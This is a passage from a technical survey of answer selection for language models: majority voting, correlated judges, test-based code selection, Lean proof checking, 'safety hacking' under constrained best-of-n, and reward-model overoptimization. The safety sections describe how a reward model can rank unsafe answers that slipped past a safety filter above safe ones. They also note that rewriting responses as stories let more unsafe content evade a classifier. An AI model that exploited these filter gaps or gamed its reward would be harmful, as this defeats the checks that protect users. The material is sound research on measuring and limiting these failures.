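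To see when this does harm, let Tₖ be the probability that a majority of k judge calls accepts a correct answer, and Fₖ the same for a wrong answer. The ceiling with k calls is pTₖ/(pTₖ + (1 − p)Fₖ), which rises when Fₖ/Tₖ falls. Asking k judges instead of one therefore lowers the ceiling exactly when

Fₖ/F₁ > Tₖ/T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by more than it multiplies true ones.

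In one of Iyengar's examples, 60% of wrong answers each convince 75% of judges, and the other 40% each convince 5%. With one judge, F is 47%. A majority vote among very many judges accepts every answer that convinces more than half of them, so F rises to 60%. If every judge accepts the same 90% of correct answers, voting leaves T at 90%, and precision falls from 56% to 50% for a base model that is right 40% of the time. But if each correct answer convinces 60% of judges, voting raises T from 60% to 100%, and precision for the same model improves from 46% to 53% despite the same rise in F.

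Real judges showed both patterns. On MATH-500, going from one call to nine raised the acceptance rate of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, a factor of 1.05, and that of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, a factor of 1.03. The ceiling fell on 61% of the problems, though its average barely changed, and the eight extra calls per answer brought no improvement. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, nine calls cut false acceptances by a quarter and raised true ones by 7%, which improved the success rate with 64 candidates by 4.8 points.

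Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measures how much independent evidence a panel contains. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of φ, the panel is worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

independent votes, which can never exceed 1/φ. Nine models from seven developers judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth 2.2 votes. The panel was right 72.0% of the time, against 71.8% for its best member, and on two similar datasets the best member beat it. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right in more than 99.9% of such cases.

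The correct label in this test was the majority view of 100 people, who disagreed about many of the sentence pairs. Some of the shared errors may therefore be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. That can't be the whole explanation, because the panel was worth only 2.0 votes on a different task, comparing pairs of answers from language models.

Choosing more varied judges has limited benefit. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) finds that a panel of ten open models provided as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Pairs of judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 for different models. Switching to another model family or prompt style did not remove the shared errors.

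Base models also tend to succeed and fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B come from different companies, but their success rates have a correlation of 0.80 across the problems in MATH, the larger set that MATH-500 comes from. Iyengar estimates that splitting the draws between them would gain 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6 points.

### Why votes settle on the most common answer

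Majority voting among the candidates also has limited accuracy, because it converges on the base model's most common answer. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, prove this from the law of large numbers. As n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches the probability that the base model gives it. The vote's success rate on each problem therefore approaches 100% if the most common answer is right and zero if it is wrong. Across a set of problems, it approaches the share on which the most common answer is right.

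The right answer can win with less than half of the votes. If the base model is right 30% of the time, a large vote almost always succeeds when no single wrong answer comes up more than 5% of the time, but almost always fails when one comes up 40% of the time.

Bay and Yearick measured both effects on 256 answers to each MATH-500 problem from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a very small model. At least one answer was correct on 88% of the problems, but voting levelled off at 45% accuracy after about 64 samples. Correct answers made up more than half of the votes on only 20% of the problems. So on more than half of the problems that voting got right, the model was usually wrong, but its wrong answers were split among many alternatives. Brown and colleagues found a similar gap with the larger Llama-3-8B-Instruct. In Iyengar's reanalysis of their 128 MATH problems, voting accuracy stays near 43%, while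 the share of problems with at least one correct answer reaches 98%.

Voting can also do worse than no selection. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that for small models, a vote among 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most of the hard science problems tested. It also reports that in a few samples, which take little compute to generate, neither the level of agreement nor the model's uncertainty about each token predicted which problems were safe to vote on.

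Newer models often write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched this reasoning on and off in the same models and collected 74,944 answers. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same problem were more likely to match when reasoning was on. Agreement among a reasoning model's samples is therefore weaker evidence of correctness than it looks. The practical loss was modest because reasoning also left fewer problems on which a vote could change the outcome.

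Weighting the votes by the model's confidence did not reliably beat a plain vote in any of the 280 combinations of weighting method, model and dataset that Althoubi tried. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time.

Another option is to let a further round of reasoning or checking overrule the vote. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) counts separately how often this replaces a wrong answer with a correct one and how often it does the reverse, since the two can cancel out in overall accuracy. Letting another model overrule the vote could improve a weak base model's results, but the comparisons did not show that this was better than using the more accurate model alone.

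### Better checks

Improving the check raises the ceiling it sets. In the 2% task example, cutting f from 10% to 1% raises the ceiling from 16% to 66%, and cutting it to 0.1% raises it to 95%. To reach 95% with the original check, the base model would have to be right about two thirds of the time.

For code, even a few tests make a large difference. In *Pareto Optimal Code Generation*, Orlanski, Roberts and colleagues (2026) selected among 64 programs for each problem in CodeContests, a set of competition problems. Taking the most common program gave a success rate of 2.6%. Filtering the programs with one test before taking the most common raised the rate to 15.7%, and filtering with ten raised it to 17.1%. Running every test gave 20.7%, the most that selection could achieve here because success meant passing all of them. Running every test was also about forty times slower than running ten.

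Working out the correct output for a difficult test input can be as hard as solving the problem. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *Scaling Agentic Verifier for Competitive Coding* by generating inputs without outputs. A program runs every candidate on each input and groups those that produce the same result. Each candidate in the largest group gets a vote, and after many inputs the program returns the candidate with the most votes.

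This works only if the inputs make correct and faulty programs produce different outputs, which random inputs seldom do. Ma and colleagues therefore trained a 30-billion-parameter model to search for better inputs. It receives a problem and two candidate programs, runs the programs, examines the results, and writes code that generates a new input. Its training reward was 1 if the programs gave different outputs, 0 if they gave the same output, and −1 if the input broke the rules of the problem.

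The table shows success rates for 64 candidates from another model of the same size, with up to 512 inputs per problem for the two methods on the right.

| Benchmark | One program | Reward model | Random inputs | Trained search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USACO | 62.8% | 61.9% | 70.2% | 74.5% |
| LiveCodeBench | 66.2% | 68.0% | 70.4% | 73.7% |
| OJBench | 28.9% | 29.3% | 34.1% | 34.9% |
| ICPC-Eval | 16.6% | 13.6% | 22.2% | 25.8% |
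| CodeForces | 33.2% | 32.8% | 40.1% | 46.4% |

The trained search came first on all five benchmarks, though on OJBench it barely beat random inputs. Its largest gain was on CodeForces, but that result calls for some caution because Ma and colleagues built the benchmark's tests with the same procedure they had used for the training data. The method also still selects a program by vote, now on what the programs do, so it can select a wrong program when most candidates share a bug.

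The search found wrong programs that the benchmarks' own tests had accepted. On one problem, two programs had passed every official test, but on a newly generated input one returned 159 and the other 167. The second program had ignored one of the problem's constraints. Adding inputs like this to a test suite would lower f for everyone who later uses it.

A proof checker is the limiting case, with f practically zero and a ceiling of 100%, so a developer can keep sampling answers for as long as the budget lasts. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody needed to read every line to trust the result. Sutherland (2026) reports in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that all 175,187 files compiled, that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three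 standard axioms, and that two independently written checkers accepted the whole proof.

None of those checks could establish that the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) treats that as a separate criterion. The statement was part of Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it. Two programs then confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement.

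Few formal statements are scrutinised closely. If someone translates a problem into Lean and mistakenly assumes something impossible, such as a prime number divisible by four, the checker will correctly accept a short proof of any conclusion. When a language model writes both the statement and the proof, sampling until something passes favours mistranslations that are easy to prove. The false acceptances then come from the translation, and they again limit the precision of the accepted answers.

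## How ranking can favour unsafe answers that passed the filter

In constrained best-of-n, a reward model ranks the candidates that a learned safety filter has accepted, and the share of unsafe answers among those returned can change with n, the number of candidates drawn. When a program instead returns the first answer that passes a check, drawing more candidates doesn't change the share of wrong answers among those it returns. Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, worked out when the share of unsafe answers rises. They define safety hacking as returning an answer that passes the learned filter but is unsafe, so abstaining because nothing passes does not count.

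### Contamination and amplification

Suppose a base model answers a prompt unsafely 5% of the time, and the filter accepts one in ten unsafe answers and nine in ten safe ones. Then 0.5% of all sampled answers are unsafe and accepted, and 85.5% are safe and accepted, so about 0.6% of accepted answers are unsafe. Wachi and colleagues call this contamination. Picking an accepted answer at random would return an unsafe one about 0.6% of the time at any n.

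Ranking can greatly raise or lower this figure. If the reward model scores the unsafe answers that passed the filter below all the safe ones, a pool of 100 almost never yields an unsafe answer. If it scores them above all the safe ones, the same pool yields one 39% of the time. This amplification from 0.6% to 39% happens after filtering, so a developer can't detect it by measuring the filter's error rate.

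The filter's accuracy does limit contamination. Suppose the filter gives each answer a safety score from 0 to 1 and accepts scores of at least b. A perfect filter would give every unsafe answer a 0, so any unsafe answer that passes has an error of at least b. Let e be the filter's root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) and q the share of answers it accepts. The contamination is then at most

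e² / (b²q).

With e = 0.1, b = 0.95 and q = 0.83, that is 1.3%. Amplification has no comparable limit except the factor of n that applies to any scorer.

### Which survivor wins

The program returns an unsafe answer when the highest-scoring unsafe survivor beats every safe one. To estimate how often that happens, pick any score t and define two probabilities for a single draw:

- S(t) is the chance that the answer is safe, passes the filter and scores above t.
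- U(t) is the chance that the answer is unsafe, passes the filter and scores above t.

If the pool contains no safe survivor above t and at least one unsafe survivor above t, the program must return an unsafe answer. The chance that no draw is a safe survivor above t is (1 − S(t))ⁿ. Subtracting the chance that there is no survivor of either kind above t gives a lower bound:

P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − S(t))ⁿ − (1 − S(t) − U(t))ⁿ.

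Swapping the roles of safe and unsafe gives a lower bound on the chance of returning a safe answer, and so an upper bound on safety hacking:

P(unsafe answer returned) ≤ 1 − [(1 − U(t))ⁿ − (1 − U(t) − S(t))ⁿ].

Both hold at every t, so one can choose the value that makes each bound tightest.

Suppose 1% of draws for a prompt are unsafe, pass the filter and score above every safe answer. If t is the highest score of any safe answer, then S(t) = 0, U(t) = 0.01 and the lower bound becomes 1 − 0.99ⁿ. The program returns an unsafe answer with probability 0.10 at n = 10, 0.63 at n = 100 and 0.99 at n = 500, which are the highest probabilities any scorer could produce with the same candidates.

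In less extreme cases, we can estimate how often the program returns an unsafe answer from the expected numbers of safe and unsafe survivors (answers that passed the filter) with high scores. If a pool contains on average 0.1 safe and 3 unsafe survivors above some score, the program returns an unsafe answer at least 85% of the time. If the two averages are swapped, it does so at most 15% of the time.

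As n grows, the rate of safety hacking approaches 100% if the unsafe survivors have the heavier upper tail. This means that the threshold t can rise with n so that the expected number of safe survivors above it shrinks to zero while the expected number of unsafe ones grows without limit. If this holds for 5% of a product's prompts, the overall rate eventually reaches at least 5%, however well the system does on the rest.

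Ranking can favour unsafe answers even without heavy-tailed errors. If true quality is bounded and the reward model's errors are roughly Gaussian but more spread out on unsafe answers that passed the filter than on safe ones, unsafe answers eventually rank first as more are sampled. Yano and colleagues found the same for correct and incorrect answers.

### Small average errors

Both learned scores can be almost perfect on average and the program can still return an unsafe answer nearly every time. Wachi and colleagues prove this with a model that can give only two answers:

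1. The model gives a safe answer with probability 1 − ε and an unsafe one with probability ε.
2. The filter scores the safe answer correctly but gives the unsafe one exactly b, just enough to pass.
3. The two answers are equally good, but the reward model overrates the unsafe one by some amount ξ.
4. The unsafe answer therefore wins whenever it appears among the n draws, which has probability 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

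The root-mean-square errors are b√ε for the filter and ξ√ε for the reward model. With ε = 1/10,000, b = 0.95 and ξ = 1, both are about 0.01. The program still returns the unsafe answer 63% of the time with 10,000 draws and 99% of the time with 46,000. A smaller ξ would not change these percentages, because best-of-n selection depends only on which score is higher.

The proof is correct, but how much it matters depends on n. Safety hacking becomes likely only when n is around 1/ε or larger. At n = 64, the program in this example returns the unsafe answer only 0.64% of the time, and making ε smaller lowers that further. A small enough ε protects a developer who keeps n fixed, but that protection gradually weakens if the developer raises n as computation gets cheaper.

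The argument also assumes that the filter accepts some unsafe answers that the base model produces. This is a modest assumption for a learned filter and a difficult prompt. A stronger assumption is that, among the answers that pass, the unsafe ones have a heavier upper tail of reward scores. This doesn't follow from the filter being imperfect, since a reward model could just as well give its highest scores to safe answers. The assumption holds in the two-answer example because Wachi and colleagues constructed the example that way.

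Ranking can favour unsafe answers when the reward model was trained only on helpfulness and the user asks for something harmful. A detailed answer that complies is often more helpful, in the narrow sense, than a refusal. The reward model will therefore tend to score it higher, and any compliant answers that the filter missed will be near the top. On a request for a cake recipe, helpfulness and safety seldom conflict, so ranking by helpfulness is less of a concern.

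### A simulation

Wachi and colleagues first tested the theory on three kinds of simulated answers. Safe answers that pass the filter make up 39% of draws and have a true quality of 0.8. Unsafe answers that pass make up 1% and have a true quality of 0.2. The remaining 60% fail the filter. The reward model's errors are Gaussian, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on the safe answers and 1.0 on the unsafe ones that pass.

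With one draw, 2.3% of the returned answers were unsafe, close to the 2.5% expected under these settings. With 8,192 draws, 99.96% were unsafe, and average true quality fell from 0.79 to 0.20. The expected unsafe rate is about 14% at n = 100 and 69% at n = 1,000, so most of the increase occurs in pools of hundreds or thousands. Choosing at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the unsafe rate near its original level throughout.

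Two controls isolated the cause. When the errors on unsafe answers had the same small spread as those on safe ones, safety hacking disappeared by n = 32 and quality settled at 0.8. When the filter never accepted an unsafe answer, safety hacking did not occur at any n. Intermediate settings gave intermediate results. For example, when the errors on unsafe answers had a standard deviation of 0.6, the rate of safety hacking was 70% at n = 8,192.

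The simulation's result was almost certain because its settings satisfy the conditions of the theorem. It does not show whether real reward models meet those conditions.

### The same answers ranked by two reward models

For the main experiment, Wachi and colleagues collected prompts from three public datasets that test whether a model will assist with harm. After removing duplicates, they had 714 prompts for testing and another 179 for choosing settings. They sampled 256 responses to each prompt from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters, for a total of 228,608. They then filtered the responses with Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier from Meta, accepting those it estimated had at least a 95% chance of being safe.

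The Beaver reward model then ranked the remaining responses. A selected response counted as safety hacking if it had passed Llama Guard but a third model, the classifier released with the HarmBench safety benchmark, classified it as unsafe. The researchers repeated the selection with 100 random orderings of the candidates and left out cases in which no response passed the filter.

With Beaver as the reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% at n = 1 to 13.4% at n = 256. With Skywork-Reward-V2 instead, and the same responses, filter decisions and safety labels, the rate at n = 256 was 6.8%, lower than with a single draw.

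The program returns an unsafe answer either when every answer that passed the filter is unsafe, in which case the ranking makes no difference, or when some are safe but an unsafe one outranks them all. The last two columns split the rate at n = 256 between these two cases. The final row repeats the Beaver experiment with ShieldGemma, a safety classifier from Google, as the filter.

| Filter and reward model | Unsafe at n = 1 | Unsafe at n = 256 | Only unsafe answers available | Unsafe answer outranked a safe one |
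|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard, Beaver | 9.1% | 13.4% | 1.6% | 11.7% |
| Llama Guard, Skywork | 9.1% | 6.8% | 1.6% | 5.3% |
| ShieldGemma, Beaver | 12.1% | 14.8% | 1.0% | 13.8% |

The 1.6% is the same for both reward models because they ranked the same candidates, so the whole difference between them comes from cases in which a safe answer was available. With Beaver, the program chose an unsafe answer over a safe one more than twice as often as with Skywork.

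Wachi and colleagues attribute the rise with Beaver to this second component, which grew with n while the first shrank. That growth alone is weak evidence. With only one candidate, there is nothing to outrank, so the component starts at zero for any reward model, and it would grow even if the program picked survivors at random. It grew with Skywork too, from zero to 5.3%, while the total fell. The better evidence for amplification is that best-of-n with Beaver moved further above random choice as n increased, and that a different ranking of the same candidates reversed the trend.

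Larger pools add prompts for which the filter accepts few responses. With ShieldGemma, no response passed in 14.2% of cases at n = 1, but in only 1.3% at n = 256. If the added prompts are riskier, the average could rise without any amplification. The comparison with random choice controls for this because both methods select responses to the same prompts.

The rise with ShieldGemma was just 2.7 percentage points. The standard errors of the two rates were 1.0 and 1.3 points, so this repetition supports the main result only weakly.

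### Why the reward models differed

Wachi and colleagues also plotted how often the safe and unsafe answers that passed the filter reached each score. A larger share of the unsafe answers than of the safe ones reached the highest scores with the Beaver reward model, but the reverse was true with Skywork. The theory's central premise therefore held for Beaver and failed for Skywork, at least within pools of 256.

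Beaver's training helps to explain this. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) had people compare responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They trained the Beaver reward model only on the helpfulness comparisons and trained a separate cost model to measure harm. In one of their examples, a question about how to become a serial killer, a full answer wins on helpfulness and a refusal wins on harmlessness. Beaver was not designed to detect harm, so a system that ranks answers with it relies on the filter to remove every unsafe answer.

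*BeaverTails* (2023), which describes an earlier stage of the same project, reports no significant correlation between the helpfulness score and people's safety labels, so on average unsafe answers scored about as high as safe ones. But best-of-n returns the highest-scoring answer, and an average over all responses does not show whether the highest-scoring ones are mostly safe or unsafe.

Beaver is also a weak reward model in general. On the difficult chat comparisons in *RewardBench* (2024), a test of reward models, it chose the better response only 28.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained the models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* on 26 million carefully selected comparisons. The version in the experiment scored 96.7% on the safety questions of a newer edition of that test, and 82.8% on a separate set of harmlessness comparisons. Skywork thus differs from Beaver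 in general quality as well as in how it scores safety, and we can't tell from an experiment with two reward models which difference mattered more.

Either way, the result suggests that safety should count in the ranking as well as in the filter. One way to do this is to subtract a harm estimate from the score, as Chittepu and colleagues do. This would help most if the estimate came from a different model than the filter, since the filter has already classified every remaining answer as safe. When Pandit and colleagues ranked ten responses with a penalty for estimated harm, more than 90% of the selected answers were safe.

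### Limiting the amplification

Another remedy is to select less aggressively. Wachi and colleagues propose constrained pessimistic sampling, which belongs to a family of methods that treat high scores with suspicion. It works as follows:

1. Draw n candidates and discard those that fail the filter.
2. Clip the remaining reward scores to a fixed range, so that none can be extreme.
3. Give each survivor with clipped score r the weight max(0, (r − λ)/β), with λ chosen so that the weights average 1.
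4. Return one survivor at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

The developer sets β, and a smaller β makes the program favour high scores more strongly. Suppose three survivors score 1, 2 and 4. With β = 0.5, the program always returns the third. With β = 1, λ is 1.5 and the weights are 0, 0.5 and 2.5, so the program returns the third survivor with probability 5/6 and the second with probability 1/6. With β = 4, the program can return any of the three, and it returns the third 47% of the time.

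No survivor's weight can exceed 1 + R/β, where R is the width of the clipping range. If κ is the contamination, the program therefore returns an unsafe answer with probability at most (1 + R/β)·κ. This limit doesn't depend on n, and it is the same kind of guarantee that a quantilizer gives. Wachi and colleagues state a different one, which follows from a limit on the average squared weight:

| P(unsafe answer returned) − κ | ≤ √((R/β)·κ·(1 − κ)).

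The simulation used κ = 2.5%, R = 4 and β = 1. With these values, the formula with the square root allows up to 34% unsafe answers, and the simpler limit allows up to 12.5%. The actual rate stayed between 1.5% and 2.4% at every n, while the rate for constrained best-of-n approached 100%. Lowering β weakened the protection. At n = 8,192, the rate was 4.2% with β = 0.1 and 15.2% with β = 0.02.

In the language-model experiment with Beaver, pessimistic sampling kept safety hacking closer to the rate for random choice than best-of-n did. With Skywork, it returned unsafe answers more often than best-of-n (8.7% versus 6.8% at n = 256). This can happen because the formula with the square root limits movement away from κ in both directions. Skywork usually scores safe answers highest, so selecting strongly for high scores removes unsafe answers that the filter missed. Pessimistic sampling selects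 less strongly and removes fewer of them.

A developer who doesn't know whether a reward model favours safe or unsafe answers can use the method to guard against the worst case, but gives up some benefit if the reward model turns out to be good. Finding out which answers the model favours requires a sample of answers that passed the filter, with reliable safety labels. The method also can't reduce the rate of unsafe answers to zero, because it treats every answer that passed the filter as acceptable.

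### How far the results reach

The HarmBench classifier is a doubtful standard. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) compared it with the majority view of three people on 100 responses, half of them unsafe. The classifier was right 83% of the time and flagged 22% of the safe responses. Llama Guard 3, the filter in the experiment, was right 92% of the time and flagged 12% of the safe responses. The size of this gap is uncertain because the sample was small, but the standard may well be less accurate than the filter.

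This matters because the experiment counts a response as safety hacking when it passes Llama Guard but the HarmBench classifier flags it. In the sample that Eiras and colleagues used, Llama Guard missed 4% of unsafe responses and the HarmBench classifier missed 12%. If their errors were independent, about 85% of the responses that passed Llama Guard but were flagged by the HarmBench classifier would have been safe. The share could be quite different in the main experiment, where the HarmBench classifier can't have flagged 22% of safe responses, because it flagged only 9.1% of all responses that passed the filter. But many of that 9.1% may be false alarms.

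Part of the difference between Beaver and Skywork could come from the classifier's errors, because these depend on style and the choice of reward model affects the style of the selected answers. When Eiras and colleagues had a model rewrite the responses as stories, the share of unsafe responses that the HarmBench classifier missed rose from 12% to 36%, although people judged the rewritten versions the same as the originals. False alarms at a constant rate would inflate all the figures without creating a difference between Beaver and Skywork.

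Responses that one classifier has already misjudged are especially hard to grade. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports human labels for 6,642 responses that another safety classifier had marked as harmful. On a balanced subset, four classifiers, including the HarmBench one and Llama Guard 3, matched the human labels only slightly more often than chance. The subset leaves out the many easy cases, so it understates the classifiers' overall performance. But answers that passed the filter and on which two classifiers disagree are hard cases too, and nobody checked them by hand in the experiment with Beaver and Skywork.

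Wachi and colleagues used a second evaluator, OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, to rate the selected answers from 0 to 1 under a rubric that gave a 0 to anything unsafe or useless. With Beaver, these ratings fell as n grew, while Beaver's own scores rose. This supports the finding that selection made the answers worse, though not necessarily less safe, because a useless answer also gets a 0.

The rates apply only to prompts like those in the experiment, which all came from collections designed to draw out harmful answers. Ordinary requests would probably produce far fewer unsafe answers that pass the filter. All the responses came from one small model released in 2024. A stronger base model might write fewer unsafe answers, but those might be harder for a filter to recognise. The theory covers only complete answers that are sampled independently and filtered once, not searches in which earlier scores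 influence later candidates.

We also can't assume that Skywork's good result would hold for larger pools. Skywork might score an unsafe answer above everything else, but if that answer appears only once in 10,000 draws, a pool of 256 would usually not contain it. Gui and colleagues prove that results from a finite pool can never rule out a decline at a larger n.

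## How often selection by a learned score goes wrong

In theory, as n increases, the answers that a reward model selects can keep improving, stop improving, or get worse. To find out which happens in practice, researchers increase n and grade the selected answers by a better standard than the reward model's score. That standard differs between studies. Checking against an exact answer works for mathematics but not for essays. Human ratings work for both, but they are slow and expensive.

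In 2021 Cobbe and colleagues graded solutions to school mathematics problems by their final answers and found that the success rate began to fall beyond 400 candidates. Measuring how quality changes with n takes very many ratings if humans do the grading, because quality differs little between nearby values of n.

### A large model in place of human judges

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* replaced the people with a model. Three OpenAI researchers took a reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its score as the truth. They called it the gold model. The experiment had four steps:

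1. A base model with 1.2 billion parameters answered a broad range of written instructions.
2. The gold model scored pairs of answers to the same prompt, and the higher-scoring answer counted as the better one. This produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons.
4. Best-of-n selected answers by a smaller model's score, and the gold model graded the winners.

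The gold score of the winners first rose and later fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. A simple formula fitted the gold score:

gain in gold score = d(α − βd), where d = √KL.

Here KL is the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n − 1)/n, and α and β are positive numbers fitted to each reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Because d is the square root of the KL divergence, doubling it requires four times the divergence and therefore a very large pool of samples. For example, if the gain peaks at n = 64, best-of-640 keeps 90% of the peak gain, best-of-60,000 keeps 40%, and the gain disappears only near n = 900,000. Under this formula, a developer who overshoots the best n by a factor of ten therefore loses little.

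The researchers chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions on pools of up to 60,000. They also found that α and β change smoothly with the size of the reward model. More training comparisons gave higher gold scores, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance.

The size of the base model mattered less than the researchers expected. A 6-billion-parameter model wrote better answers than the smaller one and gained less from selection. But for both base models, the gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between the two reward models' scores was almost the same.

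The gold score is itself a learned score, so a fall in it shows that two reward models disagree, not that people would like the answers less. If the gold model overrates long answers, longer answers will score as better in the experiment. The training labels were also perfectly consistent with the gold score, whereas people often disagree with one another. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* therefore shows how the damage varies with n and with the reward model, but not how often it occurs with the reward models developers use.

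### School mathematics and an older reward model

The most common recent example uses GSM8K, the school mathematics problems that Cobbe and colleagues collected, and measures true quality by whether the final answer is correct. The reward model comes from OpenAssistant, a 2023 project to build an open chat assistant. Huang and colleagues plotted accuracy against n for several base models. Accuracy rose at first and then fell as n grew, even though the selected answers had high reward scores.

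Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the size of the effect in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*. They drew 512 answers to each of 1,319 test problems from three small base models and selected among them with two reward models. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a single answer to the best of 256.

| Base model | OpenAssistant | Skywork-Reward-V2 |
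|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.2 | +23.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.5 | +15.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.5 | +3.1 |

With the OpenAssistant scores, the best n for Qwen was 1, so selection never helped. Accuracy for the other two base models peaked at some n below 256, and at 256 it was lower by at least 0.6 points for Gemma and 0.8 for Llama. These losses are small, and a better reward model would have improved accuracy by more than that. The two reward models are about the same size (1.4 and 1.7 billion parameters), so size does not explain the difference. The Skywork model is two years newer, and its developers trained it on far more comparisons.

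Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, report much larger falls with an OpenAssistant reward model and the same Llama base model:

| Problems | Highest accuracy at any n | Accuracy at n = 512 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks) | 17.3% | 1.7% |

The format of the answers may be part of the explanation. In the GSM8K examples that Yu and colleagues print, the prompt asks for the final number after a row of hash signs, and a grader may mark a correct answer wrong if it appears in another form. The figures for the other two sets suggest that this happened often. A smaller Llama model from the same family reached 45% on MATH-500 by majority vote in Bay and Yearick's test, so 11.5% is surprisingly low. Many BigBench-Hard tasks are multiple-choice, and guessing would score far above 1.7% on those. Some answers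 may also have hit the length limit before reaching a conclusion.

A reward model that doesn't penalize answers for ignoring the requested format will select some that a program can't use. This failure is different from bad reasoning, and a developer could prevent it by discarding badly formatted answers before ranking.

The two studies also disagree about Skywork. Yu and colleagues found that two smaller Skywork models, with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters, did worse than OpenAssistant on GSM8K, and that their performance also rose and then fell. Differences in reward model size and grading may both have contributed to the disagreement.

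The repeated use of this example doesn't show that the problem is common. Huang and colleagues and Yu and colleagues were both testing remedies, so they needed a reward model that goes wrong. Yu and colleagues say they concentrated on OpenAssistant partly because it was a strong baseline for demonstrating reward hacking.

### An audit of 65 pairings

Gui and colleagues looked for failures more systematically, using a public collection of scored answers called PPE. They examined 13 reward models on five tasks: competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions, questions from many academic subjects, short Python programs, and instructions that a program can check. Each task had about 512 prompts with 32 responses each, from four base models released in 2024. They measured true quality by whether a response was correct. For the Python programs, this meant passing unit tests, which can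 miss bugs.

For each of the 65 pairings of a reward model with a task, they compared the four highest-scoring responses to each prompt with all 32 responses to it. A reward model has a bad upper tail on a task if its top four responses are correct less often than the average response. This happened in six pairings, all on the Python programs from MBPP+.

| Reward model | Correct program outscores a wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost between best n and n = 32 |
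|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 points |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 points |
| Nemotron-340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 points |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 points |
| InternLM2-7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 points |
| Starling-7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 points |

None of these is an accurate reward model with a hidden flaw at the top. All six rank correct and wrong programs about as well as a coin flip, or worse. The best n also agrees with a result from Yano and colleagues: a second draw helps exactly when a correct answer outscores a wrong one more than half of the time. The two reward models above 50% have a best n of 2, and the four below it have a best n of 1. (The match could have been less exact, since the figures are averages over many prompts.)

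Only Eurus showed a statistically clear rise followed by a fall. With Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, selection made results worse from the start. The losses for Skywork-Llama and the smaller InternLM2 model could be due to chance, given the number of pairings tested. Nemotron has 340 billion parameters, so even a very large reward model can fail on a particular task.

The base model mattered too. The four programs Eurus scored highest were correct more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, by 13 percentage points, but less often than average when Claude 3 Haiku did, by almost the same margin. The loss between the best n and n = 32 was 1.1 points with Llama and 17.8 with Haiku. The other five reward models in the table also ranked their top programs well with some base models and badly with others. A developer who switches base models therefore can't rely on an earlier test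 of the reward model.

The restriction to code depends slightly on how many responses count as the upper tail. If it is the top two of 32, one pairing on the science questions also counts as bad. If it is the top eight, Eurus no longer does.

### The same answers in four input formats

A separate experiment shows how a change in the input can make a usable reward model fail. Gui and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to generate 256 answers to each problem in MATH-500 and GSM8K, then scored them with four newer reward models. When the reward models received the question and answer normally, none of the eight combinations of model and dataset showed a statistically clear fall in accuracy as n grew. Accuracy peaked before n = 256 in seven of them, but then fell by at most 0.7 points. In five of the eight, the best n was 24 or less, so drawing hundreds of candidates mostly wasted computation.

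The researchers then changed the reward models' inputs. The table shows the results for one reward model, Tulu-3 8B, on the same MATH-500 answers. Brackets give 95% intervals, and a negative number would mean accuracy rose.

| Input to the reward model | Correct answer outscores a wrong one | Best n | Accuracy lost by n = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question and the answer | 74% | 64 | 0.5 points (−1.2 to 2.2) |
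| The answer alone | 58% | 4 | 6.0 points (3.2 to 8.8) |
| "[Question omitted]" and the answer | 70% | 96 | 0.8 points (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| A question from another problem and the answer | 61% | 16 | 1.0 points (−1.4 to 3.4) |

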